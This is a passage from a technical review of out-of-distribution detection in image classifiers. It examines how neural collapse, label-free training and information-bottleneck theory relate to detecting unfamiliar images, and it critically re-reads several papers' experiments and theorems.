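On the ViT, the ratio alone is slightly worse than the largest logit alone, but their product beats both. The product also beats both on DeiT and the ResNet-50, where the ratio alone does much worse. The geometry therefore adds information that the logits lack, but it cannot replace them. ViM also beats the residual alone on all four networks.

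NECO's results call for caution because Ben Ammar and colleagues chose the number of main directions separately for each unfamiliar dataset, taking the value with the lowest FPR@95. Users of a deployed detector could not do this, because they do not know in advance which unfamiliar images will arrive. The results changed little once the number passed a certain threshold, so this tuning may have helped NECO only slightly, but its lead over ViM on the ViT is only two points.

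The chosen numbers of directions also fit poorly with the theory. Under full collapse on CIFAR-10, features would vary along only nine directions. For the ResNet-18, the best choice out of 512 was 130 directions for detecting CIFAR-100 images and 250 for SVHN.

With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, NECO on a ResNet-18 reached an AUROC of 88.6% against SVHN, compared with 77.3% for the maximum softmax probability. Against CIFAR-10, NECO did worse than the softmax score, with 70.3% compared with 75.4%. Ben Ammar and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-100 containing all of CIFAR-10's labels, but CIFAR-100 has no class for cats, dogs or horses. A simpler explanation is that new classes resembling the familiar ones have features in the same main directions, so NECO cannot distinguish them.

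Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, also tested NECO on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Its FPR@95 was 83.5% on iNaturalist and 17.5% on Textures, whereas Ben Ammar and colleagues had reported 62.7% and 51.5%. NECO's performance evidently depends heavily on the particular network or on implementation details.

None of these tests varies the degree of collapse while holding everything else fixed. Ben Ammar and colleagues suggest that their ViT detects better than their ResNet-18 because it is more collapsed. But the ViT had also been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 92.2%, compared with 78.6% for the ResNet.

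### Two degrees of collapse in one network

Harun and colleagues tried to control collapse directly by building networks in two parts, an encoder that resists collapse and a projector that encourages it. They compared the features from each part, using ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, as the familiar set.

To keep the encoder from collapsing, they add a penalty to the loss. With each feature scaled to length one, $\bar z_n$, and $N$ images in a batch, it is

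$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \log \min_{i\neq n} \lVert \bar z_n - \bar z_i\rVert$$

The penalty depends on the distance between each image's features and those of its nearest neighbour in the batch. A distance of 0.1 contributes 2.3, a distance of 0.001 contributes 6.9, and the contribution grows without limit as the distance approaches zero. The method also replaces batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the other images in the batch, with group normalisation, which uses only the image itself.

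The projector has two layers whose weights form simplex ETFs and stay frozen during training. Each simplex has one vector per layer output, 2,048 in the first layer and 512 in the second, so the simplexes do not by themselves arrange the 100 class means in a simplex. The network still has to learn features that the frozen layers map to a tight cluster for each class. The projector's output is scaled to length one before it reaches the final classifier.

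Harun and colleagues measured two kinds of error on eight other datasets: CIFAR-100, STL-10, flowers, birds, aircraft, pets, artistic renditions of ImageNet classes (ImageNet-R), and NINCO, a set of objects outside ImageNet's classes. Detection error is FPR@95 with the energy score. Transfer error is the error of a probe trained on the frozen features to classify the new dataset. The averages, in percent, are:

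| Network | Part | NC1 | Detection error | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.175 | 87.62 | 41.85 |
| | Projector | 0.393 | 65.10 | 66.36 |
| ResNet-18 | Encoder | 1.762 | 86.17 | 47.72 |
| | Projector | 0.341 | 69.70 | 63.08 |
| ResNet-34 | Encoder | 0.737 | 85.06 | 50.65 |
| | Projector | 0.252 | 70.52 | 61.60 |
| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.769 | 90.89 | 52.63 |
| | Projector | 2.748 | 83.16 | 63.53 |
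| ViT-Small | Encoder | 1.610 | 91.37 | 51.05 |
| | Projector | 0.822 | 82.14 | 62.61 |

In all five networks, the more collapsed features are better for detection and worse for transfer. Harun and colleagues conclude that no single set of features can serve both purposes well, and that a network should use its projector for detection and its encoder for transfer.

They found a similar pattern across the layers of the VGG17. On four unfamiliar datasets, NC1 had a correlation of 0.77 with detection error and −0.60 with transfer error, so the more collapsed layers detected better and transferred worse. Before computing the correlations, they rescaled the errors on each dataset so that the best layer scored 0 and the worst scored 1. The correlations therefore measure how consistently the errors move with NC1, not the size of the effect.

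Results vary widely between the datasets behind these averages. Moving from the VGG17's encoder to its projector cut the detection error on CIFAR-100 from 98.1% to 48.2%, but on aircraft only from 99.7% to 99.0%. Some of the "unfamiliar" images also show familiar things. ImageNet-100 includes nearly twenty dog breeds, STL-10 has a dog class, and the pets dataset shares breeds with ImageNet-100, such as the boxer and the Chihuahua, so accepting a photograph of a boxer as familiar is arguably not an error.

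### Is collapse the cause?

A network's layers differ in more than their degree of collapse. Features from later layers have been through more processing, and in these networks the projector's output also has a fixed length. The VGG17's encoder and projector have different classification errors on familiar images, 15.5% and 12.6%, which implies that the encoder's logits came from its own classifier. Energy depends entirely on the logits, so part of the difference in detection could come from the two classifiers.

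A better test compares the same part of the network across different versions. Harun and colleagues trained many variants of the VGG17 to justify their design choices. These are the results for the projector, sorted from strongest to weakest collapse:

| Version | NC1 | Detection error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier also frozen as a simplex | 0.088 | 69.49 |
| No penalty on the encoder | 0.260 | 67.46 |
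| Wider projector | 0.320 | 69.73 |
| Batch normalisation in the encoder | 0.372 | 69.47 |
| Projector with one layer | 0.375 | 87.37 |
| Full method | 0.393 | 65.10 |
| Double penalty on the encoder | 0.428 | 65.87 |
| Squared loss instead of cross-entropy | 0.469 | 71.84 |
| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 74.00 |
| No scaling to length one | 0.579 | 68.93 |

Harun and colleagues emphasise the comparisons that fit their account. Freezing the projector strengthened collapse and lowered detection error by 8.9 points, and scaling to length one also strengthened collapse and lowered the error by 3.8 points. But five versions in the table, including the most collapsed, have a lower NC1 than the full method, and all five are worse at detection. Across all ten versions, the correlation between NC1 and detection error is only 0.07.

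The one-layer projector is the clearest counterexample. It is almost exactly as collapsed as the full method's projector, but its detection error is 22 points higher. It is also no better at detection than its own encoder, which is much less collapsed, with an NC1 of 1.673 and a detection error of 86.55%.

Comparisons with ordinary networks raise the same problem. A standard VGG17, without a projector or the penalty, had an NC1 of 0.766 and a detection error of 94.92%. The encoder of the modified VGG17 was much less collapsed, with an NC1 of 2.175, but had a lower detection error of 87.62%. For ViT-Tiny, the full method lowered detection error from the standard network's 90.17% to 83.16%, although NC1 rose from 2.467 to 2.748. More than half of that improvement came from CIFAR-100 alone, and results on pets got worse.

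The standard networks were also surprisingly poor detectors, although both classified about 85% or more of the familiar test images correctly. A detector that guesses at random has an FPR@95 of 95%, so the standard VGG17 did no better than chance, and the standard ResNet-18, at 97.40%, did worse. Energy may have been the wrong score for them. Harun and colleagues used label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence and so discourages large gaps between logits. This may have removed differences that the energy score depends on. They report no other score, so their experiments cannot distinguish a change in what the features contain from a change in how well the energy score works on them.

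### The cost to transfer

The link between collapse and poor transfer is easier to explain because collapse shrinks within-class differences that a new task may need. In a small experiment with ten ImageNet classes, Harun and colleagues raised the weight of the spreading penalty from 0 to 1. Average transfer error fell steadily from 77.8% to 65.0%, while error on the original ten classes rose from 9.2% to 12.8%.

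Even here, NC1 is an incomplete guide to transfer, because features can vary a great deal within classes without varying in ways that help with a new task. The VGG17 encoder trained with a squared loss had collapsed about as little as the one trained with cross-entropy, with an NC1 of 2.267 compared with 2.175, but its transfer error was 59.56%, nearly 18 points higher. Freezing the final classifier as a simplex gave an encoder with even weaker collapse (an NC1 of 3.794) and a transfer error of 57.42%.

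The trade-off also depends on what each task requires of unfamiliar images. The detector only has to flag a bird as outside the 100 familiar classes, while the probe has to distinguish 200 bird species. If the features mapped all birds to one point far from the familiar classes, detection would be perfect, but the probe could not tell the species apart.

### Scaling features to length one

Much of the argument that collapse helps detection comes from Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They found that L2 normalisation, which divides each feature by its length, made networks collapse earlier and improved detection. Harun and colleagues cite this result as evidence that tight classes help detection, and Ben Ammar and colleagues cite it for the claim that collapsed models detect better.

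However, normalisation produced both effects, so the result does not show that the first caused the second. Normalisation also stops a network from lowering its loss by making features longer, and it changes what energy and similar scores measure.

Harun and colleagues' own test of normalisation has the same ambiguity. Normalising the projector's output lowered its NC1 from 0.579 to 0.393 and its average detection error from 68.93% to 65.10%. About two-thirds of that reduction in error came from the flowers dataset, where the error fell by 20 points, while the error on ImageNet-R rose by 3.4 points. The detection error with the encoder's features also fell, from 90.16% to 87.62%, although the encoder became less collapsed.

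Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, also cites Haas and colleagues but argues that forcing tight classes harms detection. Ray keeps L2 normalisation in the detector and credits it with inducing early collapse. But the classifier trains on unnormalised features. The detector normalises them only after training, when it measures distances, so this step cannot affect how the network collapsed. The two studies therefore use the same operation for different purposes, and their results do not contradict each other.

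### Forcing classes to be compact

Ray's main evidence concerns CenterLoss, an extra term in the training loss that penalises the squared distance between each feature and a centre for its class. It pulls the features of a class together directly, whereas cross-entropy does so as a side effect.

Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and combined features from an early and a late layer. The detector computes a Mahalanobis distance on the normalised features, the largest cosine with a class mean, and the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is high when the network is unsure. A small network then merges the three numbers into one score. Unlike the other detectors here, this one learns from unfamiliar examples, namely 5,000 SVHN images and some random noise. Ray tested it on separate SVHN images, on 50 classes of CIFAR-100 chosen to be unlike CIFAR-10, and on noise. The AUROC values,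 in percent, were:

| Training | SVHN | CIFAR-100 subset | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With CenterLoss | 91.63 | 89.55 | 99.80 | 93.66 |
| Without CenterLoss | 93.72 | 90.79 | 100.00 | 94.83 |

CenterLoss increased the ratio of between-class to within-class distances from 2.5 to 7.5 and slightly raised accuracy, but detection was worse on all three datasets.

The averages differ by 1.17 points, and chance could account for much of it. Ray trained the version with CenterLoss from five random starting points, and its average AUROC ranged from 92.09% to 94.48%, with a standard deviation of 0.85. The version without CenterLoss had only one run. That run scored higher than all five of the others, which suggests that CenterLoss may hurt detection, but a second run might not score as high.

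Ray offers two explanations but tested neither. Tight classes may leave less room between clusters, so that unfamiliar images end up closer to familiar ones. Tight classes may also make the Mahalanobis distance less reliable, because it divides by the variance within classes. Ray adds $10^{-5}$ to each variance to keep the division stable. If CenterLoss pushed the variance in some directions far below that constant, the constant would determine the scale there, and the distance would lose its sensitivity to small deviations. If the second explanation is right, the harm would be specific to the Mahalanobis score, and a nearest-neighbour distance might avoid it.

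The experiment is also weak evidence about neural collapse as Papyan and colleagues defined it. The networks trained for at most 40 epochs, the study measured compactness as a ratio of distances, and CenterLoss shapes features differently from long training with cross-entropy. The study still shows that a large increase in compactness need not improve detection.

### Digits that look like photographs

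Peng and colleagues attribute a different failure, which they call the simplicity paradox, to neural collapse. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 and tested the k-nearest-neighbour score on MNIST digits. Although digits look nothing like the training photographs, the FPR@95 was 31.3%, worse than the 29.4% on one collection of scene photographs.

Their explanation is that the main directions of the features dominate the distance. In the WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the variance in the main directions was 28 times that in all the others, and on CIFAR-100 it was 490 times. A digit might resemble a familiar image in the main directions and differ from it only in the residual, where the difference is too small to affect the total distance.

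Suppose familiar images have a typical nearest-neighbour distance of 0.30 in the main directions, with a standard deviation of 0.05. In the residual, their typical distance is 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.005. A digit has a distance of 0.30 in the main directions and 0.12 in the residual. Its total distance is $\sqrt{0.30^2 + 0.12^2} = 0.323$, which is less than half a standard deviation above the 0.301 of a typical familiar image. In the residual alone, the digit is 20 standard deviations above the typical distance.

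The remedy, D-KNN, computes a nearest-neighbour distance in each part separately, expresses each distance in standard deviations from its normal value, and averages the two. On the WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, it lowered the FPR@95 on digits from 31.3% to 2.3%, and the average over seven datasets from 36.8% to 26.7%.

The method works in this case, but the results do not establish that collapse caused the problem. Peng and colleagues compare the digit's displacement with the length of a whole feature. A nearest-neighbour score depends instead on the distances between familiar images of the same class, which collapse reduces. If all the familiar distances in the example shrank tenfold and the digit's residual distance stayed at 0.12, its total distance would be at least 0.12, compared with about 0.03 for a familiar image, and the digit would be easy to detect. The high ratios of 28 and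 490 mostly reflect differences between classes, which hardly affect the distance to a neighbour of the same class. In this account, the blind spot comes from variation that remains within classes, so further collapse should reduce the blind spot unless the digit's displacement also shrinks.

Peng and colleagues do not report NC1, but their results with other scores and networks show how much the blindness varies. These are values of FPR@95 on MNIST, in percent, for networks trained on CIFAR-100:

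| Score | WideResNet | DenseNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.01 | 62.9 | 19.1 |
| k-nearest-neighbour | 31.3 | 1.6 | 83.5 |
| D-KNN | 2.3 | 5.5 | 54.9 |
| ViM | 97.0 | 41.5 | 96.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 100.0 | 98.6 | 100.0 |

On the WideResNet, energy detects almost every digit, so the network's logits already contain the information that the nearest-neighbour score misses. On the DenseNet, the plain nearest-neighbour score works better than the remedy. ViM does badly on the WideResNet even though it uses the residual, where Peng and colleagues locate the missing signal, possibly because digits produce short features. Their residuals would then be small in absolute terms, so ViM would tend to miss them. The same residuals could still be large relative to the feature's length, which is what D-KNN measures after normalisation. Short features would also tend to have small logits,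 which energy detects.

Peng and colleagues also applied the nearest-neighbour score to networks trained with the supervised contrastive loss. They describe these networks as often more severely collapsed than those trained with cross-entropy. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the FPR@95 on digits was 6.5% for the contrastive network and 24.2% for the cross-entropy network. The averages over all seven datasets were 10.9% and 30.3%, respectively. If the contrastive network was more collapsed, stronger collapse went with better detection of digits.

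## Detectors trained without labels and unseen classes of the same kind

Training without labels neither draws the images of a class together nor pushes different classes apart. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) argue in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that a detector trained this way can fail completely on unseen classes that look like the familiar ones. They support this with a theorem and a benchmark. The theorem assumes that a network discards whatever its training task does not require, and researchers have disputed that assumption since 2018.

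### Sufficient and minimal representations

The theorem uses mutual information, the measure that appeared in the definition of domain features. For an input $x$ and its feature $z$, in bits, it is

$$I(x;z) = \sum_{x,z} p(x,z)\log_2\frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}$$

It is zero if $x$ and $z$ are independent, and one bit if $z$ reveals only the answer to a single fifty-fifty question about $x$.

A representation $z$ of an image $x$ is sufficient for a task $y$ if it keeps everything in $x$ that helps to predict $y$. Formally, $I(x;y \mid z) = 0$, so the image provides no further information about $y$ once $z$ is known. The image itself is always sufficient. A sufficient representation is minimal if one can compute it from any other sufficient representation, which means that it contains only what is needed to predict $y$.

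The information bottleneck loss combines the two aims:

$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y)$$

The first term penalizes all the information $z$ retains about the input, the second rewards information that helps with the task, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them.

Suppose that two independent, evenly split bits describe every photograph in a collection completely. The first, $x_1$, is the person (Ann or Ben), and the second, $x_2$, is the expression (smiling or neutral). The training task is to name the person. With $\beta = 2$, the possible features compare as follows:

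| Feature | $I(x;z)$ | $I(z;y)$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Expression | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Person and expression | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The person alone gives the lowest loss. Adding the expression costs one bit and earns nothing.

### Label blindness

The same result holds for any input made of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, if the task $y$ depends only on $x_1$. What a feature retains about the input splits into a useful part and a superfluous part:

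$$I(x;z) = I(z;y) + I(x;z \mid y)$$

Every sufficient feature has the same useful part, so the one with the lowest loss has the smallest superfluous part. The smallest possible superfluous part is zero, because the answer $y$ is itself a sufficient feature with nothing superfluous. When the superfluous part is zero, $z$ provides no information about the image, including $x_2$, beyond what $y$ provides. Since $y$ is independent of $x_2$, $z$ contains no information about $x_2$.

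This argument also covers tasks that are not independent of the labels. If $\ell$ is any label that depends only on the image, then $I(\ell;z) \le I(\ell;y)$, which means that a minimal feature $z$ contains no more information about $\ell$ than the training task's answer $y$ does.

In self-supervised training, $y$ is a surrogate task, such as predicting an image's rotation. If the surrogate task depends only on $x_1$ and the class labels only on $x_2$, a minimal feature contains no information about the labels. Yang, Yu and Desell call this label blindness. A detector that uses only such features could not tell a withheld expression from the familiar ones, whatever score it computed.

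Detectors train only on familiar classes, so the proof has to show that choosing those classes does not change what the network learns. Selecting photographs by expression does not alter the proportions of Ann and Ben, because expression and identity are independent bits. The surrogate task is therefore the same on the selected photographs as on the whole collection.

However, this step assumes that the network treats withheld images as it treats familiar ones, which does not follow from the loss. Suppose the training set contains three of four expressions. One network always outputs the person's identity. Another does so for the three familiar expressions but outputs a special value for the fourth. Both have the same loss, since the loss covers only training photographs, but the second network detects the fourth expression perfectly. The assumption is plausible for faces that differ only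 in expression, but without it failure is not guaranteed.

### Withholding classes from one dataset

Yang, Yu and Desell test for label blindness with their adjacent OOD benchmark, in which they randomly withhold a quarter of a dataset's classes and use their images as OOD data. When all the classes share one visual context, the withheld images are in-domain OOD.

The main experiments use three datasets. The first contains about 36,000 faces, each showing one of seven expressions, such as anger, fear or surprise. The second, Stanford Cars, has 196 classes that often differ only in model or year. The third, Food-101, has 101 kinds of dish. Each experiment ran three times with different classes withheld.

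The supervised detector was a ResNet-50 that used the maximum softmax probability as its score. The self-supervised detectors used the same architecture, trained either with the contrastive method SimCLR or to predict rotations. They scored images by the distance to a near neighbour or by the Mahalanobis distance to the centre of all training features. Another method covered parts of an image in a checkerboard pattern, used a diffusion model to fill them in, and measured how much the result differed from the original. The last detector, CLIPN, is a version of CLIP adapted for OOD detection and was used zero-shot, with no training on these datasets.

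These are the average AUROC values, in percent, including results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for some of the methods:

| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 | 85.3 | 78.3 |
| SimCLR, neighbour distance | 52.0 | 52.5 | 61.1 | 77.6 | 68.8 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 | 77.6 | 70.2 |
| Rotation, neighbour distance | 46.1 | 51.1 | 49.7 | 71.4 | 48.1 |
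| Rotation, Mahalanobis | 46.6 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 71.1 | 47.9 |
| Diffusion, perceptual difference | 54.7 | 53.8 | 52.9 | – | – |
| Diffusion, pixel difference | 55.3 | 51.6 | 52.5 | – | – |
| CLIPN, softmax score | 58.7 | 76.5 | 80.5 | – | – |
| CLIPN, "compete to win" score | 47.0 | 65.0 | 70.9 | – | – |
| CLIPN, "agree to differ" score | 44.2 | 81.1 | 84.9 | – | – |

On faces and cars, the self-supervised and diffusion detectors did little or no better than chance. Heatmaps of the SimCLR network on faces show that its features did not depend strongly on regions such as the eyebrows and mouth, which may explain the poor results. On food, SimCLR did better than chance but scored more than 14 points below the supervised network.

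The supervised network was not a good detector either. Its FPR@95 was 88.2% on faces and 88.8% on cars, compared with 95% for guessing. The results support training with labels over training without them for this task, but they do not show that labels are enough to produce a good detector.

The comparison also changes the score along with the training, because the supervised network used its softmax output and the self-supervised ones used distances. Near-chance detection could also mean that the label information is faint rather than absent, and a linear probe for expressions would test this more directly. Yang, Yu and Desell probably gave the self-supervised networks an advantage by keeping the weights from the epoch at which a nearest-neighbour classifier, which needs labels, worked best.

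The evidence that labels help is weaker on CIFAR-10. The supervised network scored about eight points higher than SimCLR, but results varied by six to eight points between runs. SimCLR with the Mahalanobis distance had a lower FPR@95 than the supervised network, at 69.1% compared with 73.0%. Yang, Yu and Desell attribute SimCLR's better performance on the CIFAR datasets to classes that look less alike, such as airplanes and dogs.

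CLIPN's results depended on its pretraining data. It beat the supervised network on cars and food with its best score, but reached only 58.7% on faces. Many captions in the pretraining data name a dish or a car's make and model next to a matching picture, while captions containing "angry" often accompany something other than a face, such as a fist. The cars and dishes withheld in the benchmark were probably not new to CLIPN, so its success on them does not show that it can detect classes absent from its pretraining.

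### Why ordinary benchmarks hide the failure

The SimCLR detector that scored 52.0% on withheld expressions scored 99.7% when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10, with an FPR@95 of 0.1%. Photographs of airplanes and frogs differ from faces in almost every way, so the detector could succeed using any property its features retained, even if they did not retain expression.

Most benchmarks take their familiar and unfamiliar images from two different datasets, which usually differ in more than their labels. In the two-bit example, this is like testing a detector of new expressions on photographs of a third person. An AUROC near 100% would show that the feature encodes who the person is, but not whether it encodes their expression.

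Whether this matters in practice depends on how likely unseen classes of the same kind are. Yang, Yu and Desell prove that a finite random sample always has some chance of missing a class. This result is weak by itself because the chance can be tiny. If a disease accounts for 1% of cases, a random sample of 1,000 cases has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing it. Their stronger argument is that datasets are not random samples over time. For example, a collection of medical images made today cannot include a disease that first appears next year.

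They also describe cases in which label blindness does no harm. A system that only has to detect whether any disease is present can safely treat a new disease as a familiar one. A collection of Second World War aircraft can be nearly complete, because no new types will appear.

### Tasks that are not quite independent

Real surrogate tasks are rarely independent of the labels. For this case, Yang, Yu and Desell use Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can predict a label from a feature that contains little information about it. If $e$ is the probability of an error and there are $K$ possible labels, then

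$$H_b(e) + e\log_2(K-1) \ge H(\ell) - I(\ell;z)$$

Here $H(\ell)$ is the entropy of the label, the uncertainty about it before seeing the feature, and $H_b(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$. For seven equally common expressions, $H(\ell)$ is 2.81 bits, and the inequality gives these minimum error rates:

| Information about the label (bits) | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 71% |
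| 0.5 | 51% |
| 1 | 34% |

With no information about the label, one can only guess, and six guesses in seven are wrong. Yang, Yu and Desell use the term approximate label blindness for features with so little label information that predictions remain unreliable. But the minimum error rate falls quickly as information increases, and with one bit the bound allows correct answers about two times in three. Fano's inequality gives only a lower bound on error, so a feature with plenty of label information can still perform badly with an unsuitable score. The bound also applies to errors in naming a class, which is a different task from noticing that an image belongs to none of the familiar classes.

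The contrastive task is closely related to the labels, because knowing which image a copy came from would also determine its class. But the network can match copies without using every property of the image. Telling 512 faces apart takes nine bits of information, which hair, pose and lighting might supply without the expression. Whether the features contain the label therefore depends on which properties the network learns to use, and these can't be inferred from the task alone. The linear probes on ImageNet showed that the features contain a lot of label information for many photographs.

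Rotation prediction comes much closer to the conditions of the theorem. The training procedure picks the angle at random, so the angle is independent of the class. If the upright orientation of an image can always be recognized, a minimal feature would contain only the angle, and detection should be at chance on every dataset. The results on faces, cars, food and CIFAR-100 fit this prediction, but the 71% on CIFAR-10 does not. Either the network retained more than the angle, or it responded to the withheld classes in a way that the training loss does not determine.

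### Do networks discard what they don't need?

Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy or a contrastive loss. Unlike the information bottleneck loss, neither contains the term $I(x;z)$, so the theorem applies only if networks compress their inputs even when the loss does not explicitly reward compression. Yang, Yu and Desell rely on *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) to support this assumption.

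Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks to give a yes-or-no answer to 12-bit inputs, which have 4,096 possible patterns. They estimated mutual information by dividing the range of each neuron's output into 30 bins and treating outputs in the same bin as equal. The layers first gained information about both the input and the label, then lost information about the input over a much longer phase. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of SGD and believed the compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting.

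Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the compression phase but traced it to the activation function. The original networks used tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. As the weights grow during training, more outputs fall into the two outermost bins, and a neuron that uses only two bins conveys at most one bit. With ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the estimated information kept rising. Training on the full dataset at each step, which removes the randomness of SGD, made little difference. Compression also didn't reliably accompany good performance on new data, since some tanh networks compressed while overfitting.

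One of their experiments is closer to what label blindness requires. They trained a linear network on 100 inputs, 30 that affected the answer and 70 that were pure noise. The network's total information about the input did not fall, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then declined while it was still learning from the other 30. A network can therefore lose irrelevant information without an overall compression phase. But strict label blindness requires this information to reach zero, not just decline.

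### The trouble with measuring information

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explain why the binned estimates cannot be read as true values of mutual information. A trained network normally computes its features without randomness. In that case, if the inputs vary continuously and the activation function is smooth and strictly increasing, like tanh, the mutual information between input and features is infinite. For a finite set of inputs it is almost always constant, because different inputs get different features, even if the features differ only slightly. For the 4,096 patterns it is 12 bits throughout training, so the measured decline cannot have been a decline in mutual information.

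In the two-bit example, suppose the feature is $z = x_1 + 0.001\,x_2$, with each bit equal to 0 or 1. The expression, $x_2$, hardly affects $z$, but $z$ still reveals both bits exactly, and would do so even if the coefficient were a millionth. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduces the information about the expression to about 0.002 bits. With a standard deviation of 0.0001, almost the full bit remains. The amount of information depends on a noise level that the researcher chooses.

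Goldfeld and colleagues put the noise in the network itself by adding a small random number to the output of every hidden neuron. On MNIST, networks with noise of standard deviation 0.05 averaged 50 validation errors, the same as networks without noise. The mutual information in these noisy networks is finite, and it fell when the features of images from the same class moved closer together. They found the same clustering in networks without noise and showed that the binned estimate measures it. Earlier studies had therefore measured a form of the clustering that NC1 describes and called it compression.

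Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviewed 20 studies. Six observed compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results. The studies used different networks and estimators, and Geiger warns that results from different estimators are not directly comparable. He concludes that a good classifier does not seem to need a minimal representation.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

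Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, turn the link with clustering into a bound. They divide the features by the greatest length a feature can have and add noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $V$ is the average squared distance of the rescaled features from their class mean, the superfluous information, in natural units of 1.44 bits, satisfies

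$$I(x;z \mid y) \le \frac{V}{2\sigma^2}$$

Neural collapse makes $V$ small on the training images, and Sakamoto and Sato bound how far its value on new images can differ. The choice of noise still matters a great deal, because for $V = 0.0001$ the bound is 0.005 units at $\sigma = 0.1$ but 50 units at $\sigma = 0.001$, which rules out almost nothing.

Although the analysis concerns classifiers trained on labels, the inequality holds for any set of classes, including the answers to a surrogate task. Rotation prediction has four such classes, one for each angle, so full collapse would remove all information about what the image shows. In contrastive training, each image is its own class, so collapse would merge only the altered copies of that image. This may be why SimCLR scored higher than rotation prediction on all five datasets in the adjacent benchmark.

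Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, repeated the original experiment with five activation functions and found compression only with tanh. They propose a different measure, based on information the inputs provide jointly but not separately, and it shows compression with all five. This result doesn't support the label blindness theorem, because the theorem's proof is about ordinary mutual information.

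The most direct recent evidence for compression without class labels comes from language models. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) followed a seven-billion-parameter model through pretraining. Its features first gained information about the text and then slowly lost some of it, approaching the theoretical limit for predicting what comes next. Smaller models compressed little late in training. The estimate of information scales each feature to length one and measures how evenly the features spread over directions, so it too describes geometry and could miss faint information.

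In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tried to reconstruct small patches of each layer's input from that layer's output, instead of estimating mutual information. They tested nine image networks trained on ImageNet. In seven of them, the share of the variation they could recover fell from nearly all in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last, counting only layers whose filters span more than one pixel. These figures are lower limits, since a more flexible decoder often recovered more.

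They then replaced the trained weights of each layer with random ones. If training caused the loss, the random layers should have preserved more of their input, but the difference between trained and random weights varied across architectures. The number of directions in which the input patches varied, relative to the number of outputs available to represent them, predicted the loss better. Much of the information loss in a deep layer may therefore be due to the layer's size, whether or not the training task needed that information.

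## Classifiers trained on one visual domain

The label blindness theorem concerns networks trained without class labels. In *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), Yang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to networks trained with labels. They argue that if all the training images share one visual context, training on labels removes the domain features, so the network can no longer distinguish a pathology slide from a photograph. In their experiments, classifiers trained on narrow datasets are much worse than a frozen DINOv2 at detecting images from other domains. But the theorem does not by itself predict this result, and the size of the failure depends heavily on which OOD score is used.

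### The theorem and its proof

Yang and colleagues divide each image $x$ into domain features $x_d$ and class features $x_y$. They assume that the two parts are independent and that the class features alone determine the class $y$. The network computes its feature $z$ from the image without randomness, and $z$ is sufficient, so it keeps everything that helps to predict the class. Finally, they assume that training finds the sufficient feature with the lowest information bottleneck loss, $I(x;z) - \beta I(z;y)$. The theorem then concludes that

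$$I(x_d; z) = 0$$

The proof compares the entropies of the possible features. Because $z$ is a function of $x$, the first term of the loss is just the entropy $H(z)$. The second term is the same for every sufficient feature, so the best one has the lowest entropy. This entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(z) = I(x_y; z) + H(z \mid x_y)$$

The first part is at least $H(y)$, because $z$ has to contain the class and the class depends only on $x_y$. The second part is whatever $z$ contains beyond the class features, and this can come only from $x_d$. A feature that contains the class and nothing else has entropy $H(y)$, so when the entropy of $z$ is at its minimum, the second part must be zero. Then $z$ depends only on $x_y$, which is independent of $x_d$.

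For example, suppose that six tissue types are equally common and that the stain comes in two equally common shades, whatever the tissue:

| Feature | Sufficient for the tissue type? | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Shade | No | 1.00 |
| Tissue type | Yes | 2.58 |
| Tissue type and shade | Yes | 3.58 |

The shade alone has the lowest entropy but carries no information about the tissue. Of the two sufficient features, the one without the shade has one bit less entropy.

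Like the label blindness theorem, this one depends on the disputed assumption that networks compress their inputs even when the loss does not reward it. Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice, and use Fano's inequality to extend the argument to networks that keep a little domain information.

### A label that never varies

Single-domain data creates a problem of its own for the theorem. Every training image has the same domain label $d$, for instance "pathology". A constant has no entropy, so no feature can contain information about it:

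$$I(d; z) \le H(d) = 0$$

This is true of any feature, including DINOv2's features and the raw pixels, so it cannot explain why a supervised ResNet misses a digit that DINOv2 detects. The paper's appendix excludes variables with zero entropy, but the proof assumes that $d$ is constant, which means it has zero entropy. The appendix therefore excludes the case that the theorem is meant to cover.

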